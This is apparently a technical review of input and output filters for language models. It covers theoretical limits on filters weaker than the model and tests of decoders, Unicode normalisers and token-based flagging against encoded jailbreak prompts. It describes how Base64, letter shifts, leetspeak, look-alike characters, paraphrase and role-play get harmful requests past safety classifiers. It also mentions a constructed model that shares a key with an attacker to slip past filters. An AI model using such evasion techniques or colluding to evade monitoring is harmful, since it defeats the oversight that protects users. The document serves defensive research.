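Finite-state transducers can't decrypt with a supplied key if keys can have any length. A message decodes to all a's exactly when the ciphertext matches the key, because every difference between their letters is then 0. The inputs that decode this way are therefore the strings w#w, such as "milk#milk". If a transducer could decrypt every message, these strings would form a regular language, but they don't. There are more possible keys than states in any finite automaton, so two different keys, v and w, lead to the same state, and an automaton that accepts w#w also accepts v#w.

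The strings of a's form a regular language, but their preimage is not regular, which rules out both two-way transducers and Bojańczyk's pebble machines. Limiting the key length makes a finite-state version possible, but a one-way transducer needs at least one state per key, which is 26⁸, or about 209 billion, for eight-letter keys.

The same thing happens if the prompt states a full substitution table. Because the table has a fixed length, a finite-state transducer could in principle do the decoding, but it would need 26! states, while an ordinary program stores the table as 26 letters.

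### Memory, keys and unknown schemes

A pre-filter can fail to undo a cipher for three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

**Too little memory.** This is the problem with reversal, the odd-even cipher and keys stated in the prompt. The remedy is an ordinary program in place of a transducer. It solves every task in this table quickly, although no one-way transducer can do any of them:

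| Task, for texts of any length | Two-way transducer | Ordinary program |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a text | yes | yes |
| Sort accents | yes | yes |
| Undo the odd-even cipher | no | yes |
| Decode with a stated key of any length | no | yes |
| Full decoding of Base64 or percent-encoding | no | yes |

An unknown substitution table has too many possible keys to try them all, so the filter needs a search method, and more memory alone doesn't help. The computation required depends on how good the method is and how much ciphertext is available. For some modern ciphers, nobody knows a method much better than trying every key. The filter can't decode a message in such a cipher, but neither can a main model without the key.

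A pre-filter can undo only the schemes it has a decoder for, and people can always invent another. Adding one decoder is easy, but the combinations multiply. Two directions and 26 letter shifts already give 52 readings of a text, and three layers of encoding, each with its own direction and shift, give 52³, or 140,608, combinations. A readability test after each layer can remove most of them, but the rest add false alarms.

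When a prompt uses an unknown scheme but describes the rule in ordinary sentences, a language model that understands the description can apply it. A pre-filter with a fixed list of decoders would first have to turn the description into a decoder, which itself requires a capable language model. The pre-filter may still be able to flag the text as something it couldn't decode.

### The limit on filters weaker than the model

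More decoders and better searches will improve a pre-filter, but Ball and colleagues prove that no filter much weaker than the model can be complete for every possible model. Take any source of harmless prompts with enough variety. Their theorem establishes that there is a language model, and a way of writing prompts for it, with two properties:

- The prompts lead the model to produce harmful output.
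- No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell these prompts from the harmless ones.

A normaliser and a classifier together count as one filter here. The prompts look like ordinary harmless ones, unlike "nwzu", so a filter can't catch them by flagging strange text. The theorem concerns filters that let harmless prompts through, so it doesn't cover a filter that rejects everything.

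The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of time to solve, and extra processors don't help because each step needs the result of the one before. In the best-known version, from Rivest and colleagues in 1996, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after division by n. Starting from 2 with n = 33, five squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The puzzle's maker knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Five squarings amount to 2³², and exponents can be reduced by multiples of (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, so 2¹² gives the same remainder. In real puzzles, n is a product of very large primes, so a solver can't factor it in a reasonable time.

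Nobody has proved that no other shortcut exists. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) add in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the published version of the work, that quantum computers could break this puzzle, but that newer puzzles rest on a problem that may be hard even for quantum computers.

"Significantly faster" also has a technical meaning. If the model takes t steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about tᵋ steps, for some constant ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take fewer than about a million. It might not cover a classifier ten or a hundred times smaller than the main model. The published paper concludes that filtering needs resources "comparable to those used for the LLM itself", together with access to the model's internals. The theorem alone doesn't establish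 that, because it leaves open what a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power could do.

Ball and colleagues also rule out every filter that runs in polynomial time, including filters stronger than the model, if the model shares a secret key with the writer of the prompt or publishes a public key. This is the extreme case of a keyed cipher, but it requires a model that cooperates with the attacker. Another result covers filters that rewrite a prompt before the main model receives it, and holds if text can be watermarked in a way that survives the changes the filter is allowed to make. A pre-filter that rewrites only the classifier's copy falls under the main theorem instead, because the model still gets the original prompt.

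### What the theorem means for deployed filters

Ball and colleagues designed the theorem's model for the proof and gave it a special mode that ordinary models have no reason to have. They concede in their preprint that the model's behaviour may be contrived. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) say more clearly in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by the preprint's co-author Greg Gluch, that the theorem does not show that any particular deployed model is open to such prompts.

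The popular version of the result is broader. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) states in its summary that systems with filters "can never be completely safe". In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses the theorem to support the claim that monitoring cannot reliably detect harm, but correctly describes the theorem as a result about constructed models.

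Ball and colleagues have good reason to consider such models. An outside body, such as a regulator, may have to filter a model whose weights it can't inspect, so it would want a filter that works on any model. A single counterexample shows that no weak filter does. They also point to cases in cryptography where a flaw that seemed artificial later caused real damage, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

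The natural reply is that a deployed filter only has to cover encodings that the main model behind it can read, not those that every possible model could read. A message the main model can't decode can't make it do anything harmful. An engineer can test that model on many encodings and write decoders for those it understands. Ball and colleagues' own small tests fit this approach, since the encodings that got more prompts past two open classifiers included Caesar shifts and Morse code, which a transducer can undo.

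I find this reply convincing for a fixed list of encodings, but it doesn't give a guarantee.

Each new model can read more encodings, so the engineer has to repeat the tests after every upgrade. A model that can run code can also undo any cipher it can write a decoding program for. Because a model can follow a decoding rule described in the prompt, no finite list of named encodings covers everything it can read.

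Another option is to replace the separate filter with a monitor that reads the main model's internal activations. Such a monitor uses work the model has already done, which may include decoding the message. Großmann mentions monitors that use attention maps, which record how strongly a model connects the parts of a text. The theorem doesn't cover these monitors, because it concerns filters that have no access to the model's internals while they run.

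### Paraphrase

All the methods so far assume that the disguised text has a plain original that some rule can recover, but no such rule exists for paraphrase. "A small pet that purrs" means a cat, but it isn't an encoding of the word "cat". Every letter is already in its standard form, so each stage of the pre-filter leaves the phrase unchanged.

A table of synonyms could handle a few cases, such as replacing "feline" with "cat", using only a finite-state transducer. But "feline grace" is not about a cat, and "kitty" can mean a shared fund of money. The table would also need entries for an unlimited number of possible descriptions. Look-alike letters, however, can be listed because Unicode has a finite number of characters.

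It is also hard to specify what such a stage should do. A Base64 decoder is correct if it recovers every text from its encoding, and a program can prove that it does. A paraphraser would be correct if its output meant the same as its input. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe this difficulty for image classifiers. A stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign, but nobody has precisely defined which changes keep an object the same. Sameness of meaning is no easier to define, since two sentences can state the same facts but differ in tone, emphasis or purpose.

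The same applies to requests framed as fiction or role-play, and to requests that become clear only over several messages. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) note in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that keyword filters may miss a request inside a story. In their tests of simple filters, the rate of harmful output fell as the filters got more computing power, but levelled off above zero. The researchers also used keywords to decide which outputs were harmful, so the remaining rate is only a rough measure.

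A large language model could rewrite a paraphrased request in plainer words before the classifier reads it. But it would have to understand the request to do so, and could then label it safe or unsafe directly. A few lines of code can decode Base64 before the classifier judges it, but the classifier has to both decode and judge a paraphrase.

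## Tests of normalising and flagging filters

The filters in this section are ordinary chains of code, not composed transducers, so their tests measure how much it helps to rewrite or flag disguised text, not how well composition works. The accuracy results would also apply to a composed transducer, since a correctly composed one outputs the same text as its chain, but the tests don't show how fast it would run.

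### A decoder in front of Llama Guard

Yang and colleagues disguised 1,879 harmful requests from four public collections in ten ways each, which gave 18,790 jailbreak prompts. Five of the methods wrap the request in a template such as a role-play, and two hide it in a programming task. The other three change the text itself, using Base64, a Caesar shift or translation into Zulu. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81.64% of the plain requests but less than 58% of the disguised ones.

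Their own system, DecipherGuard, did much better on the three methods that change the text:

| Method | Llama Guard blocked | DecipherGuard blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar shift | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

These figures are for the full system, which has two parts. One is the decoding layer, and the other is fine-tuning, in which Yang and colleagues trained Llama Guard further on 940 of the jailbreak prompts. To separate the two, they also tested each part without the other:

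| Version | Jailbreak prompts blocked | Combined score | Implied false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 57.65% | 75.88% | 0.1% |
| With decoding | 76.23% | 87.26% | 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.31% | 95.64% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 96.44% | 1.1% |

The combined score is √(D × (1 − F)), where D is the share of jailbreak prompts blocked and F is the share of 2,000 harmless prompts blocked. The last column comes from solving this formula for F.

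Decoding alone raised average detection across all ten methods by 18.58 percentage points, with almost no extra false alarms. If the whole gain came from the three methods that the decoder can undo, average detection on those three rose from 13% to about 75%.

But fine-tuning alone did about as well on the same prompts, missing 7.69% of all jailbreak prompts. Even if all the missed prompts were in Base64, a Caesar shift or Zulu, the fine-tuned classifier still blocked 74% of the prompts in those three forms without decoding anything. Adding the decoder to this classifier gained only 1.74 points overall.

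A classifier is unlikely to learn to read Base64 from about a hundred examples. It more likely learned that text that looks like Base64 is unsafe, since every training example that Yang and colleagues describe is labelled "unsafe". It might therefore also block a harmless message in Base64. The test could not detect this, because all 2,000 harmless prompts were in plain text. With a decoder, the classifier can judge the message's content.

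The test was also easy for the decoder, because Yang and colleagues had written a decoding step for each of its three encodings. The results don't show how the system would handle hexadecimal or leetspeak. The published algorithm also applies its decoders to the whole prompt as alternatives. If Base64 decoding succeeds, it does no further decoding, so it would remove only one layer of a nested encoding.

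The decoding layer added little delay. The fine-tuned classifier took 333 milliseconds per prompt on a graphics card, and the decoders ran on an ordinary processor:

| Step | Added time |
|---|---|
| Base64 | 0.2 ms |
| Zulu | 0.5 ms |
| Caesar shift | 37 ms |

These are medians over the whole data set. Only about one prompt in twelve was in Zulu, so the 0.5 milliseconds mostly reflects the time taken to detect the language, not to translate the prompt.

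The Caesar step is slow because it runs a language detector on each shifted version of the text. The published pseudocode stops at the first version the detector recognises as English, which for an ordinary English prompt is the unshifted text. But most prompts in the test were in English, so a median of 37 milliseconds suggests the program scored all 26 versions every time. Stopping early would remove most of this delay for ordinary prompts.

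### Tools for cleaning up Unicode

The largest test of Unicode clean-up covered here is "Fire Extinguishers Full of Gasoline". The description of the study comes from translit's *Adversarial-Text Defense*, written by the makers of one of the tested tools, who had an interest in the outcome. The study compared eight tools and plain Unicode normalisation on six kinds of disguise. It also measured how the cleaned text affected classifiers for sentiment, toxicity and news topics, for a total of 435,864 observations.

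Its main measure is exact match recovery. A test program disguises a text, and the tool then cleans both the disguised version and the original. The tool succeeds if the two results are identical. A single wrong character counts as a failure, but the measure doesn't penalise a tool for changes it makes to all text, such as turning "résumé" into "resume".

On a small set of hand-picked Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, translit recovered every text. Tools that transliterate by sound recovered about half.

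The perfect score did not hold up on a broader test. The documentation of disarm, which appears to be the same tool under a new name, gives results for 1,314 characters that Unicode lists as look-alikes of a single Latin letter:

| Method | Texts fully recovered |
|---|---|
| NFKC | 10% |
| Transliteration by sound (best tool) | 19% |
| disarm, obfuscation-removal function | 63% |
| disarm, full chain | 68% |
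| Unicode's skeleton procedure | 100% |

The skeleton procedure scores 100% only because the test used the same table to create the disguises.

According to the documentation, disarm handles about 95% of individual characters correctly, which is consistent with the much lower share of whole texts it fully restores. If a text contains eight look-alikes and the tool has a 95% chance of restoring each one, it restores all eight about 66% of the time.

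Some of the failures may not matter. The tool applies NFKC before its look-alike table, so each of the 31 characters on which the two disagree probably counts as a failure, even though NFKC usually gives the better reading.

The tool ftfy, which repairs text damaged by faulty character encoding, had the same effect as no cleaning. Unidecode, a popular tool for converting text to ASCII, significantly lowered the classifiers' accuracy because it replaced some invisible characters with visible ones, adding meaningless fragments to the text.

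Case folding lowered scores by 3.4 percentage points on classifiers that distinguish capitals from small letters. A pre-filter should therefore skip case folding before such a classifier, but use it before matching against a list of patterns. Converting real Cyrillic text to Latin look-alikes left a classifier for Cyrillic text little better than guessing, so the look-alike table is safe only for text mainly in Latin letters.

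A table also misses any look-alike it doesn't list. The translit documentation cites a 2020 study by Deng and colleagues that used machine learning to find more than 8,000 look-alikes. By the toolmakers' count, Unicode's table lacks about 89% of those that resemble letters. The disarm documentation now advises users to check their own text for unmapped look-alikes.

### Using context instead of a table

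A program that considers the surrounding words can restore a letter even if it has never seen the look-alike before. translit's makers cite a comparison on real phishing messages from BitAbuse, a 2025 study. Looking characters up in a table restored about 35% of the disguised words, while a model that used context restored about 96%. They conclude that a table should be only a fast first layer of defence.

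In *The Lies Characters Tell*, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025) used two 2024 language models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, to do the rewriting. In the direct method, the model identifies which characters to replace. In the indirect method, a program first replaces every non-Latin character with a blank, and the model fills in the blanks.

They tested both methods on 28,746 tweets into which they had inserted disguised words copied from real tweets, and on 700 real tweets whose disguises people had undone by hand. The score measures how similar the rewritten tweet is to the plain one, with 1 for identical texts:

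| Method | Inserted disguises | Real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| NFKD | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Unidecode | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Llama, indirect | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Llama, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Every method did worse on the real tweets, and both Llama methods did worse there than Unidecode. Filling in blanks works badly when a word consists entirely of look-alikes, because the model has none of the word's original letters to work from. Of the 2,433 disguised spellings that Cooper and colleagues collected, 172 consisted entirely of look-alikes.

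The comparison did not include a look-alike table, the natural alternative to a language model. Most of the disguises in the test data used Cyrillic letters, which such tables cover well. The results therefore show that a language model can beat Unidecode, a tool made for a different purpose, but not that it can beat a good look-alike table.

Rewriting did help hate-speech detectors. Cooper and colleagues ran four of them on the 700 real tweets and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most of the hateful tweets and raises few false alarms. The detectors scored between 0.24 and 0.52 on the disguised tweets. After GPT-4o-mini's direct rewriting, they scored between 0.56 and 0.69, almost matching their scores on hand-corrected versions (0.57 to 0.71).

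Training the detectors on disguised tweets also helped, giving scores between 0.70 and 0.88 without any rewriting. Scores rose to 0.92 or 0.93 when Cooper and colleagues trained and tested detectors on GPT-4o-mini's versions. But rewriting needs only about ten worked examples in the prompt, whereas training needs many labelled tweets.

This method requires a call to a language model for every text. It may be worth using on texts in which a quick check finds mixed scripts or look-alike characters missing from the table, with the table handling the rest.

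### Six disguises against a Polish classifier

Górski and colleagues tested their normaliser for Baszta, the Polish safety classifier, on 520 prompts and six disguises. Baszta sorts text into five categories, such as hate and crime, and the score is the average F1 across them. The score on undisguised prompts was 0.496.

| Disguise | Without normaliser | With normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 |
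| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 |
| Missing accents | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Several at once | 0.343 | 0.426 |

Repeated letters caused the largest loss, most of which the normaliser recovered. After normalisation, every verdict on text with look-alike characters matched the verdict on the plain text. For leetspeak, the normaliser recovered about 70% of the loss. The score for missing accents did not change because the normaliser deliberately leaves them out. Combining several disguises left a larger gap than any single disguise, even though the normaliser has a step for nearly all of them.

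Górski and colleagues point out that their normaliser undoes changes they made themselves, so the results may not hold against someone who adapts to the filter. They also trained Baszta on text with look-alikes, leetspeak and missing accents, which may be why those changes did less damage than repeated letters.

The test can't show how often the normaliser spoils harmless text, because about 97% of the prompts were requests related to crime and almost none were safe. Baszta also starts from a low score. A simple classifier that counts words and short letter sequences reached 0.462 on the same plain prompts, so the normaliser had little accuracy to preserve.

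### What small models can read

A pre-filter is most useful for encodings that the main model can read and the classifier can't. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) measured how well five small general-purpose models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, read disguised text. These models are not safety classifiers, but Llama Guard 3, which is one, is of similar size and builds on one of the same model families.

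Maddula wrote 300 harmful requests in seven forms, which gave 1,500 answers per form. A large language model then sorted the answers, partly by whether the small model had understood the request:

| Form | Misunderstood | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.27% | 22.87% |
| Added emojis | 0.13% | 20.27% |
| Invisible characters | 0.67% | 17.20% |
| Look-alike letters | 6.33% | 16.87% |
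| Mixture of disguises | 34.47% | 2.40% |
| Leetspeak | 36.47% | 2.40% |
| Base64 | 65.60% | 0.13% |

The models usually interpreted look-alike and invisible characters correctly, so a classifier of this size may need little help with them. They often misinterpreted leetspeak and Base64. For example, Mistral 7B answered one Base64 request with a supposed decoding and a recipe for tomato sauce. It also misread the leetspeak "573p-by-573p" (step-by-step) as the dimensions of an image.

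These errors explain most of the fall in harmful answers. Of the 343 requests that received a harmful answer in plain text, the models misunderstood 299 in Base64 and gave a safe response to only 34. A test that counted only harmful answers would make the models look safer than they are. The newer and larger models in Tailor and colleagues' test recovered nearly every Base64 message. A small classifier in front of one of those models would fail to read Base64 messages that the model could understand, which is the problem a decoder is meant to solve.

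Look-alike letters probably hurt Cooper and colleagues' hate-speech detectors so much more than Maddula's models because the detectors are much smaller. A single unfamiliar letter can break a familiar word into pieces that a small classifier has rarely seen together.

Maddula's figures for leetspeak and Base64 are rough because the sorting model counted more answers as misunderstandings than a human checker did. The study also included no harmless requests, so its results can't separate difficulty in reading the text from effects of the harmful content.

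### Encodings that the filters don't cover

Filters that work by decoding differ widely in the disguises they cover. This table compares three filters by the steps in their published descriptions:

| Disguise | Yang and colleagues | Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş | Górski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | yes | yes | no |
| Hexadecimal, percent-encoding | no | yes | no |
| Letter shifts | all | ROT13 only | no |
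| Look-alike letters | no | yes | yes |
| Leetspeak | no | yes | yes |
| Reversed text | no | no | no |

None of the three includes reversed text in its list. All the gaps in the table are easy to fill, unlike those left by keyed ciphers and unknown schemes.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited their own system, CASCADE, and found that the rule engine they had tested alone differed from the one in the complete system. They also give no separate result for normalising and decoding, so readers cannot tell from the main figures how much those steps contribute.

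### Flagging text by its tokens

A filter can also flag a prompt as encoded without decoding it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) does this by counting characters per token. Tokens are the pieces into which a tokeniser cuts text before a language model processes it. The usual kind of tokeniser starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the pairs that occur most often in a large collection of text, so common words end up as single tokens. Encoded text contains few familiar sequences, so the tokeniser cuts it into many short pieces.

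The filter flags any text that averages fewer characters per token than a threshold. In one example, a 613-character English passage takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar shift of three letters, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

To set the thresholds, Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways. The best threshold depends on the tokeniser:

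| Tokeniser | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy on reversed text | Accuracy on Base64, Caesar shifts, leetspeak and binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% |

The thresholds were chosen on the same prompts used to measure accuracy, but this probably matters little, since the method has only one number to adjust. The method works on texts as short as about three tokens. It also adds almost no computation, because the text has to be tokenised for the main model anyway.

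A finite automaton can't compare such an average with a threshold for texts of any length, but an ordinary program needs only two counters.

A flagging filter has the advantage of not needing a decoder for each scheme. It catches Caesar shifts without trying all 26, and it catches reversed text, which no finite-state transducer can restore. It should also catch text written with an unknown substitution table, which is just as unlike the text a tokeniser was trained on, though Zychlinski and Kainan did not test this.

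The method works less well for lightly disguised text. In the test, digits replaced nine letters wherever they occurred. If a long prompt contains only one word like "b00k", its average hardly changes. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test look-alike letters or invisible characters.

### False alarms

A filter with accuracy above 99% can still raise many false alarms, because nearly all real prompts are plain text. Each tokeniser's accuracy is the same on Base64, Caesar shifts, leetspeak and binary, which suggests that the errors are the same plain prompts falling below the threshold each time. If so, the filter wrongly flags about 0.8% of plain prompts with the GPT-4o tokeniser, 0.4% with Llama's and 1.2% with Gemma's.

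If one prompt in a thousand is encoded, then out of a million prompts the filter with the GPT-4o tokeniser flags nearly all of the 1,000 encoded ones and about 8,000 plain ones, so only about one flag in nine is correct.

Even a correct flag doesn't mean that a prompt is harmful. Zychlinski and Kainan encoded mostly ordinary prompts, including questions about a video game and about science. The test counts flagging such a prompt in Base64 as a success. Maddula notes that programmers routinely paste Base64 strings, error logs and configuration files into prompts. A filter that blocked everything it flagged would make a model much less useful to them.

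Other scripts cause further false alarms. A Chinese character often stands for a whole word, so Chinese text has few characters per token even when nothing is disguised. Zychlinski and Kainan found that the average number of characters per token is not enough to distinguish Chinese or Arabic from encoded English.

Their remedy is to run a second tokeniser, GPT-2's, which was built for English and splits a Chinese character into fragments of its bytes. The filter converts each fragment back to text separately, which produces at least one character per fragment, often a meaningless placeholder. It then adds up the lengths of these pieces and divides by the length of the original text. GPT-2's tokeniser produces six tokens for the three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?"), so the ratio is at least 2. The ratio is exactly 1 for English and also for Base64, because Base64 uses only ASCII characters.

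The filter can therefore recognise Chinese and Arabic and exempt them from the threshold, but it then has no test for disguised text in those scripts. Zychlinski and Kainan leave out this case because they know of no solid evidence that such disguises work.

Mixed prompts are another difficulty because a long plain passage raises the average and can hide a short encoded one. To catch the encoded passage, the filter can check a sliding window of, for example, five tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan demonstrate this on one prompt but give no accuracy figures.

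False alarms are likely to be more common with a window, because a long prompt contains many windows. A prompt of 200 tokens has 196 windows of five tokens. If each window has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, up to 20% of such prompts could trigger one. An unusual name or a long number may be enough to cause a false alarm.

### What to do with a flagged prompt

Because of these false alarms, a flag is more useful for prompting a closer look than for blocking. The pre-filter could run its slower decoders only on flagged prompts, so most ordinary prompts would skip Yang and colleagues' Caesar step, which takes 37 milliseconds. If a decoder produces readable text, the classifier can judge it. Only flagged text that no decoder can read would need separate handling. The token count often misses lightly disguised text, so the pre-filter would still need the fast lookup tables to catch it.

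*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for AI agents that use tools, for example to run commands on the user's computer. If the input to a tool appears to contain Base64 or hexadecimal code, the filter asks the user to approve the action. This makes sense for an agent, because the user is already present and a wrong command can do lasting damage. A public chatbot can't ask its users to approve their own prompts, so its operator would need to employ reviewers.

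A filter's block rate can understate how many harmless prompts are held up, because the filter may send others to human review. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş report that one version of CASCADE blocked only 1.51% of harmless texts, but the figure rises to 11.70% when it includes harmless texts sent to review. That version sent 68.5% of all test texts to review, a workload few operators could handle.

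A larger language model could review the flagged prompts instead. In another version of CASCADE, a local Llama 3 model reviewed 32.6% of the texts, taking 2.5 seconds for each. It turned 1,492 referrals into blocks but did not clear any flagged text. A reviewer is much more useful if it can also let harmless prompts through.

### Checking the model's answer

A classifier can also check the main model's answer. If the model answers an encoded request in plain English, the classifier doesn't have to decode anything, so this method works even for encodings that no pre-filter can decode.

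An output filter avoids blocking prompts that the model fails to decode. In Maddula's test, only two of the 1,500 answers to Base64 prompts were harmful, so a perfect output filter would have blocked just those two, while a perfect input filter would have blocked all 1,500 prompts.

The same study gives some evidence that a language model can judge answers well. The model that sorted the answers agreed with a human checker on 93 of 100 chosen at random. Agreement was lowest on whether a model had misunderstood a request or handled it safely, a distinction that an output filter doesn't need to make. But the sorting model has 550 billion parameters and received the original request in plain text. A small classifier with only the encoded prompt and the answer would have a harder task.

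Llama Guard can classify answers as well as prompts, but Yang and colleagues tested it only on prompts. CASCADE also has an output filter, but the test data contained no model answers, so the system ran that filter on a copy of the input. The results therefore measure a second input check rather than the value of checking answers. In the version without a reviewing model, this filter caused all 23 blocks of harmless texts.

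An output filter still needs a normaliser, since a model that can read Base64 can usually write it too. The answer arrives piece by piece, and the filter can stop a harmful passage only if it checks each piece before the user receives it. The normaliser's one-pass stages can process the text as it arrives, but the classifier may need several sentences to judge their meaning. The operator then has to choose between delaying the answer and letting its first sentences through unchecked.
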